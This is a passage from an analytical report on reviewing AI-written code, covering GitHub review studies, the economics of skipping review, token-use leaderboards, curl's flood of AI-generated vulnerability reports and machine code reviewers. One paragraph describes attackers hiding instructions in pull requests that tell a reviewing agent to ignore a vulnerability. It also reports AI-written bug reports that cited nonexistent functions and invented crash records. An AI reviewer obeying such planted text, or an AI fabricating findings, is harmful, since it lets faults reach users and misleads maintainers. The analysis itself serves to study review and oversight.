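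It also gives managers a reason to want shorter approval times, and Woodruff worries about how they will achieve them. A team can shorten approval times by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by approving more changes that nobody understands. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, unreviewed AI output adds nothing, so there is no benefit to skipping review. But real firms can merge unreviewed code and, under some conditions, profit from it.

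### Whether review is eroding

The Jellyfish results suggest that firms have been reviewing more. The evidence from public projects on GitHub is more mixed. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, sampled 3,000 public projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, and analysed 2,860 of them. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026.

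The share of agents' changes merged without review varied widely by type. Over the whole period, projects that sometimes merged without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructurings of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Developers may have been saving their attention for the riskier changes. If so, skipping review of tests is a questionable choice, since a weak test can let many later faults through.

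The improvement depends on what counts as a review. The authors also classified merged pull requests by who took part in discussing them, took the average within each project, and then averaged across projects:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
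| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If that person counts as the author instead, the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. A sensible reading lies between the two. The person who invoked the agent did not write the code and can spot a wrong condition in it, but they will share any misunderstanding that went into the instructions. When they are the only reviewer, nobody else on the team learns how the code works.

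The 34.5% in the table is also much higher than the 12% at the end of the period. The table covers the whole period, including the early months when most agent changes went unreviewed, and it gives every project equal weight. The weighting alone can make a large difference. Suppose a large project merges 1,000 pull requests and leaves 5% unreviewed, while a hobby project merges ten, all unreviewed. About 6% of their combined pull requests are unreviewed, but the average of the two projects' rates is 52.5%.

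Other evidence suggests that reviewers pay less attention as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in public projects between January and July 2025. They ordered each person's reviews from first to latest. Between the earliest tenth and the latest tenth, the share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

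Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after a run of changes that turned out fine. They acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. To separate these explanations, they tested whether approvals rose with a reviewer's experience or with the calendar date, and experience explained far more. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate over seven months. Experience could also make people better at using agents, since reviewers who assign the tasks themselves may learn which ones an agent handles well and how to describe them.

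*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of agent pull requests, again found that approvals rose with experience. It also tested whether the wording of comments showed declining effort, and found that it did not. There is therefore fairly good evidence that approvals rose, but only weak evidence so far that reviewers have become careless.

Faros, another company that sells engineering analytics, has reported figures that look worse. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) reports that in Faros's data, merges without any review rose by 31.3% and the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its previous length. Osmani cautions that the figures come from a vendor. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges, review may not have become less common, because a firm that merges 31.3% more pull requests and reviews the same share of them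 would have the same increase.

Much of the conflict comes from researchers measuring different things at different times. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a merged change had any human review. Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, so their data excluded changes merged without review. Their data also ended in July 2025, before most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found. Both trends could occur in the same project. For example, a project that receives ten agent changes a month might at first review five and leave one comment on each, then later review nine and leave six comments in total. The share of changes that go unreviewed would fall from half to a tenth, while the average number of comments per review would fall by a third.

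The studies do agree that review has become slower. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in a reviewer's early period to 13.5 hours in the later one, consistent with the longer waits at the Jellyfish firms. But neither public dataset is enough to establish how private firms behave, because an open-source maintainer can close an unwanted pull request without explanation, while an employee usually has to deal with a colleague's.

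### What determines how closely people review

The direction of the trends depended on the counting method, so Agarwal and colleagues collected explanations for them. They used AI models to label 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a causal theory from the results, largely by hand. The theory has 26 factors and 67 links between them.

In the theory, a team with a heavier review load may read each change less closely or spend more of its time on review. The Jellyfish firms shifted labour towards review, while the falling number of comments in the study by Yu and colleagues could be a sign of less close reading. A team that spends more time on review may still read less closely later, since many developers find review tiring and their motivation drops as it takes up more of the week.

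AI-written code may also be harder to review line for line. It tends to look clean and conventional, and reviewers who take that as a sign of quality check it less carefully. When something looks odd, there may be nobody who can explain it, because no person decided to write it that way. In the survey Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Reviewers who are sceptical of AI code, however, read more slowly and catch more problems.

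Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Because people learn partly by reviewing, a team that skims this year's changes will have less skilled reviewers next year. A team can interrupt this loop by requiring human review for risky changes and automatic checks for routine ones, but requiring a full human review of every change makes the review queue longer.

The theory is a set of hypotheses from people who chose to write about code review, including companies with products to sell and frustrated developers. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the links it proposes. Many of them can't be tested with GitHub's records of comments and approvals alone, because those records don't show how closely anyone read a change.

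## When an organisation gains by skipping review

A firm can gain by merging a change that nobody has reviewed if the review would cost more than it would save the firm. Some of the harm from a bad change may fall on users instead, so skipping review can save the firm money even when the review would have prevented more harm overall than it cost.

### A rule for one finished change

Suppose a coding agent has finished a change and the firm will merge it unless a reviewer finds a fault. As an illustration, human review pays for the firm when

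share of defects caught × chance of a serious defect × loss if it ships × firm's share of the loss > cost of the review

Say the change has a 5% chance of containing a serious defect, which would do $4,000 of damage if it reached users, and a reviewer catches 60% of such defects. If the firm bears all the damage, a review saves it 0.6 × 5% × $4,000 = $120 on average. The review takes 45 minutes, which costs $75 at $100 an hour, so it is worth doing. The numbers are only examples, but they show how easily the decision can flip:

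| Situation | Value of review to the firm | Value to firm and users together | Cost of review | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears the whole loss | $120 | $120 | $75 | Reviews |
| A queue doubles the value of the reviewer's hour | $120 | $120 | $150 | Skips |
| Firm bears half the loss | $60 | $120 | $75 | Skips |

When other changes are waiting for review, the reviewer's hour is worth $200, even though the salary stays the same, because the reviewer could prevent more damage by reading one of those changes. Skipping this review then makes sense for users as well as for the firm, as long as the reviewer actually reads a riskier change instead.

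When the firm bears only half the loss, skipping the $75 review leaves it $15 better off but leaves the firm and its users together $45 worse off. With these numbers, the firm gains by skipping the review whenever its share of the loss is below 62.5%.

Reviewers can also skim. Suppose ten minutes of reading catches 20% of serious defects. With the queue, skimming costs about $33 and prevents $40 of losses, which makes it a better choice for the firm than a full review or no review. It is also narrowly the best choice when there is no queue and the firm bears half the loss. So even if a firm requires and gets an approval for every change, it may lose most of the checking.

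The rule leaves out the other benefits of review, such as keeping code readable and spreading knowledge of it. If those were worth another $20 to the firm that bears half the loss, its review would pay. The rule also leaves out delay. If waiting for a reviewer delays features and costs the firm $50, the review in the first row costs $125 in total and no longer pays.

Better agents lower the chance of a defect. If the chance is 3% instead of 5%, the review prevents only $72 of losses, and skipping it is reasonable even when the firm bears all the losses. But someone has to know that the chance is 3%, and a team that stops reviewing a type of change loses one of its best sources of information about how often those changes are wrong. It would do well to keep reviewing a random sample.

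### Why the token price is missing

The rule leaves out the price of tokens because, by the time someone decides whether to review a change, the firm has already paid to generate it and can't get the money back. A $75 review that prevents $120 of losses is worth doing whether the agent used $2 of tokens or $200. The firm should compare the cost of review with the damage the change could do, even though it may feel wasteful to spend $75 checking something that cost $2 to make.

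The token price affects the earlier decision of whether to start the task. If a finished and reviewed change is worth $90 to the firm and the review costs $75, the task is worth starting if the tokens cost $5 but not if they cost $20. A higher token price would mean fewer changes, but it wouldn't give anyone a direct reason to review the remaining ones more carefully.

Token prices can still affect review indirectly. Cheap tokens encourage developers to start more tasks, which lengthens the review queue and makes each hour of review more valuable. They may also let a firm afford a model that makes fewer mistakes. When an AI model does the reviewing, tokens become part of the cost of review.

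### Who pays inside the firm

The rule treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the benefits and burdens fall on different employees. A developer whose manager counts merged changes benefits from every merge. Review takes a colleague's time, and if a fault appears three months later, another team may have to fix it. The developer therefore usually gains more by spending the afternoon on a second change than by rechecking the first.

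An hour of careful review delays the reviewer's own work and adds a merged change to someone else's record. A manager could also give credit for reviews, but simply counting them would reward a one-minute approval as much as an hour spent finding a fault in the payment code. Amazon has used counts of both code changes and reviews, according to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz, a senior Amazon engineer, calls such metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters.

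Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has had this problem. Its chief executive, Toby Lütke, had told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". In September 2026 he complained that some of them were producing "slop grenades", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. He meant AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

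Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving an AI-authored change. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. These are self-reports, and people may be less strict when they are busy. In the GitHub records that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers approved more agent changes as they gained experience.

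Unclear ownership is another problem in the survey that managers could fix with little effort. In the survey, 29.3% of respondents gave it as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, about twice the share for human-authored changes. A manager can require every change to have a named person who will repair it if it breaks. That person then has to deal with some of the consequences of a bad merge, and so has a reason to check the work before sending it to a colleague. Some of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed claim that reviews improve when a team doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

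### Targets for using AI

Some large firms also gave employees reasons to use more AI whether or not it helped. This led to "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible to look productive.

At Meta, an employee built an internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked more than 85,000 workers by token use and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". They used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. Some left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and suggests that Meta may still have paid more than $100 million after discounts.

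The leaderboard disappeared within days of the first press report. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken it down voluntarily. But pressure to use AI may have remained, because the company reportedly had a separate, official dashboard of token use for software engineers, and its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which the company scrapped in May 2026. Amazon had told employees that their token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several of them worried managers were watching anyway. Employees can therefore treat a measure as a target even when it isn't officially one.

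Firms have a reasonable case for encouraging staff to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, points out that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. One long-serving Meta engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer that the leaderboard's real purpose was probably to get people to use more AI. If a firm expects large gains once its staff have learned to use agents, some wasted tokens may be acceptable while they learn. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

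Terkowitz makes a more cautious version of this case in the Amazon memo of October 2026. He writes that token use and similar measures could drive up costs and complexity if managers turned them into targets, but that so far they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He encourages managers to look at the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams and check whether the heavy users produce more. That is better than a leaderboard because it involves looking at the work. But the correlation is weak support for using the metrics. Strong teams may have adopted AI sooner, and a correlation found before people start trying to raise a number may not hold once they do.

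Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that by June 2026 AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart had begun capping employees' AI use because of rising bills. The heaviest-spending firms were paying $7,500 per employee per month. Osmonbekov cites a report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a single month because it had set no limits.

The leaderboards are good evidence that employees respond to what their firms count, but weaker evidence that token targets harmed review. An agent running all night on a pointless task wastes money but may never open a pull request. Targets for merged changes or lines of code are more likely to burden reviewers, because people can meet them only by submitting code. Caps on spending don't directly address that problem, because a developer can stay under a token limit and still send a colleague a change that neither of them has understood.

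### Costs that fall on users

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Trojan Horse" externality for the harm from hidden faults in unchecked AI work. Skipping the check can be "privately rational" because the firm keeps the savings and passes part of the risk to others.

Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose two online shops each merge 1,000 changes a year and bear half of any loss, as in the third row of the table. The shop that skips review saves $15,000 a year, while its customers lose an extra $60,000. If customers can't tell which shop reviews its code, the careless one can charge slightly less and win business from the careful one. The careful shop would then have to give up some profit or skip review as well.

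How much of the loss a firm bears depends on the kind of defect. If a shop's checkout stops working, the shop loses sales immediately and somebody notices within minutes. If the checkout adds $2 too much for delivery, the shop gains money until a customer complains. If a fault exposes customers' addresses, those customers may suffer fraud months later and never connect it to the shop. So the shop has a strong reason to check that people can pay, but much less reason to check the code that stores their addresses.

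This argument explains why firms might review too little, but without figures for the share of the damage that falls on outsiders, it can't show that a typical firm does.

### Open-source maintainers

Open-source software is the clearest case of one person generating work that another has to check. Anyone may read the code and propose changes, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to accept. If a contributor saves an hour by submitting an agent's work unchecked, the maintainers spend that hour checking it instead.

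This has happened on a large scale at curl, a tool and code library with billions of installations that transfers data over the internet. Most of the burden has come from reports of security flaws rather than pull requests, but the work is divided in the same way. An AI model can write a report in minutes, and someone at curl must check whether it is true.

At first, many of the reports were false. Curl's bug bounty paid people who found security flaws. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, described an AI-written report that attributed a flaw to a function that didn't exist and included an invented record of a crash. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 because it gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems, according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program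 due to avalanche of AI slop*.

A bounty could attract so much junk because sending it can be profitable. Suppose a plausible report costs $1 to generate and one in 500 earns a $1,000 reward. Somebody who sends 500 reports spends $500 and can expect to earn $1,000. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 500 hours to learn about one real flaw.

Curl kept receiving many reports after it stopped paying rewards for them. In March it went back to accepting them through HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, and Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they had been more numerous and much better since then. By May, more than one was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day.

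Better reports created a different kind of work. Maintainers can often dismiss a report about an invented function quickly, but if a report accurately describes an obscure fault, they have to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours to days per issue, and reports rarely include a fix. The fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem.

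Critics of AI have told Stenberg to ignore such reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most are accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave users exposed. Curl's maintainers therefore can't protect their time by refusing to read the reports.

Pull requests began to add to the load in the autumn. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, one of his regular letters, Stenberg described a steep rise in changes made with AI. Some contributors answered questions with long AI-generated explanations, and he suspected that they didn't understand what their agents had produced. Curl responded by allowing each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. A contributor who has reached the limit must deal with the reviewers' comments before submitting another, so a careless submission now takes up the contributor's time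 as well as the reviewers'.

From 26 October, curl also asked people to file less serious security reports publicly on GitHub instead of sending them privately to the security team. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that public reports would let more people help. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below the "high" severity level, so the policy covers most of the work. The drawback is that attackers can also read about flaws before they are fixed, which is presumably why curl keeps the more serious ones private.

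A sender can take on more of the work, as Anthropic did with a large batch of reports to curl. Curl had joined the company's free scanning programme, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. The vulnerability reports came with code to reproduce each problem, and many included a suggested fix (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). People at curl still had to judge each one. By mid-November they had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest to be plain bugs, according to Stenberg's letter of 14 November 2026. Even at two hours each, the 45 findings would have taken one person more than two working weeks.

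The maintainers have also gained something. By late November curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record for the project, and many of them had at least some help from AI. Volunteers were submitting fixes for reported bugs. In his letter of 21 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that he was spending more time than usual on review but thought the growth in contributors was ultimately good. Users also benefit when someone finds and fixes a flaw before an attacker does. But these benefits are spread across billions of installations, while a handful of people do most of the checking.

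Curl is unusually well known, and other projects may have had a different experience. Research cited by Rahman and colleagues links AI-generated contributions to greater review pressure across open-source projects. Projects with written policies generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for what they submit.

### How much of the loss firms already bear

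One might object that the case in the third row of the table is unusual. A firm whose software fails can lose sales and customers, and its engineers have to repair the damage. If the firm bears most of the loss from a failure, self-interest will lead it to do most of the review that society would want.

Amazon's outages in March 2026 illustrate the point, although they are poor evidence about AI-written code. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, writes that customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, and that more than 22,000 people reported problems during one outage. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a failure that lasted six hours. A shop that can't take orders for that long bears much of the cost, whatever caused the fault.

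The Financial Times linked the outages to changes made with AI and reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. The newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

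An earlier incident supports the objection more directly. In December 2025 a misconfigured access role caused an outage in AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to TechTarget, Amazon said that only one region was affected and that it received no customer inquiries, yet it added safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is the company's own account, and reviewing access isn't the same as reading every code change. It still suggests that a firm may spend more on checking after a fault that did outsiders very little harm.

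Curl shows that reputation can matter even without a legal duty. The project gives its users no guarantees, but Stenberg argues that it would risk its reputation if it stopped fixing flaws. Some of its maintainers also sell support, and their customers pay partly because of the project's record. The Jellyfish firms, which moved labour from coding into review, also behaved as though they expected at least some of their mistakes to harm them.

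So the objection is probably right about established firms and failures that customers notice immediately. It is less convincing when customers can't trace the harm to its source, as with the leaked addresses. It also applies less to small firms. A start-up worth $1 million that causes $10 million of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and its founders may lose even less. Legal liability can increase the share of the damage that a firm bears, but only up to what the firm can pay.

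Reputation and outages also don't ensure that the person making the decision bears the loss. Suppose a manager earns a bonus for launching a feature in spring, then moves to another team before a fault in it brings down the service in autumn. If the firm bears the entire loss, the $75 review was worth doing. But the manager had a reason to skip it, and only the firm's own rules on review and rewards could have changed that.

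## Whether machine review closes the gap

An AI model can review a change for a few dollars or less, so a firm can check changes that no colleague has time to read. Machine reviewers find many real faults, and since September 2026 firms have been able to let GitHub's reviewer approve changes as well as comment on them. But before a firm drops human review, it needs to know which faults machine reviewers miss, and the evidence on that is limited.

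### From a change to a verdict

In March 2026 Anthropic launched a service that reviews pull requests on GitHub. Its documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes the process:

1. Several agents read the changed lines and the code around them at the same time. Each looks for a different kind of fault.
2. A second step tests each suspected fault against what the code actually does, to remove false alarms.
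3. The service merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one as a comment on the line concerned.

By default the agents look for bugs that would break the product, and they ignore formatting and missing tests. A team can change that with a file of instructions, for example by asking the agents to check that log files never contain customers' email addresses.

The service never approves or blocks a change. If a review crashes, or the firm has reached its monthly spending cap, the team can still merge the pull request without a review. A team that wants serious findings to stop a merge has to write its own check that reads the results.

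GitHub's Copilot reviewer reads linked issues as well as code, so it can sometimes notice that a sensible-looking change doesn't meet the issue's requirements. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires. In a project that requires one approval, Copilot's can now be enough. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to chosen files, and the approval lapses if the author adds new commits. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also automatically review pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent.

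Machine review was already common by March 2026. Copilot accounted for more than one in five reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

### What a review costs

GitHub publishes estimates for two levels of effort, and Anthropic gives an average for its service:

| Reviewer | Typical price per review | Can it approve? |
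|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Lite | $0.05 to $1, plus computing time | Yes, if an administrator allows it |
| Copilot, Balanced | $0.25 to $5, plus computing time | Yes, if an administrator allows it |
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15 to $25 | No |

GitHub (2026) suggests Lite for documentation and small fixes, and Balanced for complex or security-sensitive code. Anthropic built its service for in-depth reviews, which take about 20 minutes on average. Some commenters quoted by InfoQ (2026) doubted that the service's price and speed would suit teams that make a very large number of changes.

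The human review in the earlier example costs $75. A single review by Anthropic's service costs much less, but a team can set it to run again whenever the author adds commits. Five runs at $20 each would cost $100.

A human review takes the reviewer's time, whereas Copilot charges credits to whoever requests the review, or to the author of the change when a policy triggers it, as GitHub's *How model pricing works* explains. The author's side therefore pays for some of the checking, though company plans pool their credits, so an individual author may hardly notice.

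*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examines why some reviews have higher token costs than others. The researchers used 465 merged pull requests by coding agents from 246 open-source projects. Four agents reviewed each pull request for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth tried to fix the problems they found. The researchers repeated the process with three AI models, and they registered their main hypothesis and analysis before looking at any costs.

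The size of the change mattered most. The estimates imply that doubling the number of changed lines raises token use by 25% to 51%, depending on the model. Splitting a 200-line change into two 100-line changes would therefore raise the tokens needed for machine review by 32% to 60%. This is only an extrapolation from different pull requests, since nobody split any, but it runs against the usual advice to keep changes small because human review works best on them.

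The hypothesis concerned CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. Agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point, but this association disappeared once the researchers controlled for file length. The median file had 2,146 lines in the lowest-scoring group and 128 in the highest, so agents working on poor code had more to read. They used more tokens on it without leaving more comments. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which sells the score, but the paper prominently reports the file-length result. A team might therefore save tokens on machine review by breaking up its largest files, though the study doesn't establish that. The researchers also didn't check whether the agents' comments were correct.

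### The case for letting agents approve

Monperrus argues that agents can already serve every purpose of code review at lower cost than people. A human reviewer mostly reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of every function the change touches. When it finds a fault, it can immediately write a fix and run the tests. It is equally thorough at any hour. An agent can also spread knowledge by writing an explanation of every change, which Monperrus considers more dependable than a busy colleague's passing remarks.

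He is most critical of the arrangement many firms have now, in which agents write code and people have to approve it. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain an error no one would see without running the code or tracing data through it. Reading code this closely takes so long, he argues, that people approve changes because they look plausible and pass the tests. The queue still grows, because agents produce more code but the number of reviewers doesn't rise. Review then delays the firm's work and gives it little assurance that the code is correct.

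Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review every change and that a person step in only when the agent reports doubt or the change crosses a risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

The rule for a single finished change shows how strong this argument could be. In the same example, the change had a 5% chance of a $4,000 defect, and the $75 review was worth $120 to the firm. Suppose a machine reviewer has already caught 80% of the serious defects and the author has fixed them, leaving a 1% chance that one remains. If the human reviewer still catches 60% of those, the review saves only 0.6 × 1% × $4,000 = $24, less than its $75 cost. A defect would have to cost more than $12,500 for the review to pay, compared with $2,500 without machine review. So a firm could reasonably reserve human review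 for the changes that can do the most damage, as Monperrus proposes.

The 80% figure is invented, however, and Monperrus has no data of his own to replace it. Much of his evidence is about how well agents fix issues that somebody has already reported, which is easier in one respect than noticing a fault in work that looks finished. He bases the claim about careless approval on a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents. The Jellyfish firms did develop the queue he describes, but their reviewers left more comments on each change. He also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes, and when Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran their agents three times on the same pull requests, one model's token use varied considerably.

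Better studies could fix these weaknesses in the evidence. If a machine reviewer did catch four-fifths of serious defects, it would be hard to justify human review of most routine changes as a way of finding bugs, though it would still matter which defects the machine missed.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. In one extension of their model, a firm can use the cheaper of a human check or a machine check, and machine checks get cheaper as computing power grows. More and more work then appears affordable to check. But if the checking agent fails in the same ways as the agent that did the work, faults keep getting through while the firm's figures show nearly everything as checked. The firm may then deploy more agents because of those figures.

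Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, the second catches 80% of what the first let through, and together they miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If their errors coincide, the second catches nothing new and together they still miss 20%. In between,

share both miss = 4% + 16% × r

where r is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12%.

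Suppose a firm merges 1,000 changes, 50 of them with a serious defect, and each of its two reviewers finds 40 of the 50. If the reviewers' errors are independent, they would find 32 of the same defects, and only two would get past both. The firm could see from the disagreements that each reviewer misses some defects. If the errors coincide, both reviewers would find the same 40 and miss the other ten. The firm may not realize this, because the reviewers would agree perfectly.

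Catalini and colleagues assume that the correlation is high but do not measure it. Blain and Noiseux (2026) come closer to measuring it in *Broken by Default*. They gave AI models ordinary programming requests in areas where mistakes create security holes, then analysed the resulting programs with Z3, a tool that can find a specific input that triggers a fault.

A typical fault was in code that reserves memory for a list of n whole numbers, at four bytes each. If n is 1,073,741,825, the total is 4,294,967,300 bytes, which is slightly too large for a 32-bit number, so it wraps round to 4. The program reserves space for one number and then writes far beyond it, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

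Z3 proved that 90 of 250 programs written by five models were vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux asked the models to review the security of 89 of these programs, each model reviewing its own (a technical failure ruled out the other program). The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o did worst, recognising 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large did best, recognising all 17.

A model misses only some of its own mistakes when it reviews code. The model had got every program in this test wrong, yet it flagged about four in five of them when asked to review them. Asking the models to write secure code helped much less, lowering the share of programs with a suspected vulnerability from 64.8% to 60.8%. A separate review is therefore worth having even when the same model writes and reviews the code. Review also did far better than conventional scanning tools, six of which together detected only two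 of the 90 proven vulnerabilities.

A firm could not use the 79% as a catch rate in its calculations, though. All the programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%, and the test could not measure false alarms. The programs were short, and the models were directed to look for security faults. The models were also old by late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the analysis tool, which gives them an interest in showing that AI-written code needs formal checking.

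Blain and Noiseux did not ask one model to review another's programs, so their test can't show how much a firm gains by using a different model as the reviewer. The firm probably gains something, but all seven models in the larger part of the study wrote the same kind of unguarded memory request. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned it from published C code, which rarely includes the guard. Models from competing companies may miss the same flaws if they learned from the same code.

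Monperrus accepts that blind spots may be correlated within a family of models. His main remedy for missed defects is to require several agents, preferably based on different models, to agree before a change goes through. This increases false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound changes, at least one will object to 19%. He also wants reviewers to report when they are unsure, since a model may otherwise approve a change it doesn't understand.

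Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem when they all have the same misleading information. If a shop reports only that the delivery fee is wrong with a discount code, an agent might apply the free-delivery threshold to the price after the discount when the shop meant the price before it. Any number of reviewing agents could find that reasonable, and so might a human colleague who didn't know what the shop had promised its customers.

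An attacker can also hide an instruction in a pull request, such as a comment telling the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. An attacker who finds wording that works on one agent can reuse it on every project that relies on that agent, which is a good reason not to let agents alone approve changes from strangers.

### What firms have found in use

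Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

That last figure doesn't count bad comments that engineers ignored without marking them as incorrect. Anthropic also sells the product. Still, the increase from 16% to 54% suggests that many changes had been getting only a glance. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said later that they wouldn't have noticed the problem on their own.

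GitHub reports that Copilot gives feedback in 71% of its reviews and none in the rest, averaging about 5.1 comments per review. The company tracks developers' reactions and whether they resolve the flagged issues before merging, but it hasn't said what share they resolve. Since April 2026, it has let administrators distinguish people who engage with Copilot's reviews from those whose changes only receive one (GitHub, *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users*, 2026). A firm that reports machine review on 100% of its changes may have many developers who never respond to the reviews.

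Independent field results vary more. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a system at the telecoms company Ericsson, in which four agents each covered one aspect of quality. Developers judged 96% of its 206 findings correct, but only 69% of the correct ones, or about two-thirds of all findings, important enough to fix. A 2025 study at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, found that 75% of comments were valid. Curl's maintainers had a similar experience with Anthropic's free scan.

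Comments that are correct but unimportant still take the author's time. If a machine review leaves five comments and the author spends three minutes on each, those 15 minutes would cost $25 at $100 an hour, more than most machine reviews cost. A human reviewer's comments would have taken some of that time anyway, but a firm that compares only token prices with a reviewer's salary will overestimate the saving.

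All these percentages describe the comments that reviewers made, and a reviewer can miss most of the defects even if every comment it makes is correct. To learn how many it misses, a firm could plant known faults in its own code. If a machine reviewer caught 40 of 50 planted faults, its true catch rate for faults of that kind would probably be between about 67% and 89%. Having people reread a random sample of approved changes is more realistic but much slower. If 1% of approved changes still contained a serious defect, a sample of 50 would include an average of only 0.5 defective changes, so finding none would be weak evidence that the reviewer misses few defects.

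Machine review has not yet relieved human reviewers in general. Most of the Jellyfish firms had it, but their queues still grew. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a study of one company where machine review overtook human review, but the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled because each engineer was producing about twice as many pull requests. The reviewers might have been worse off without machine review, but as long as a person must also approve each change, it mostly adds a second check.

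### Which changes can do without a human reviewer

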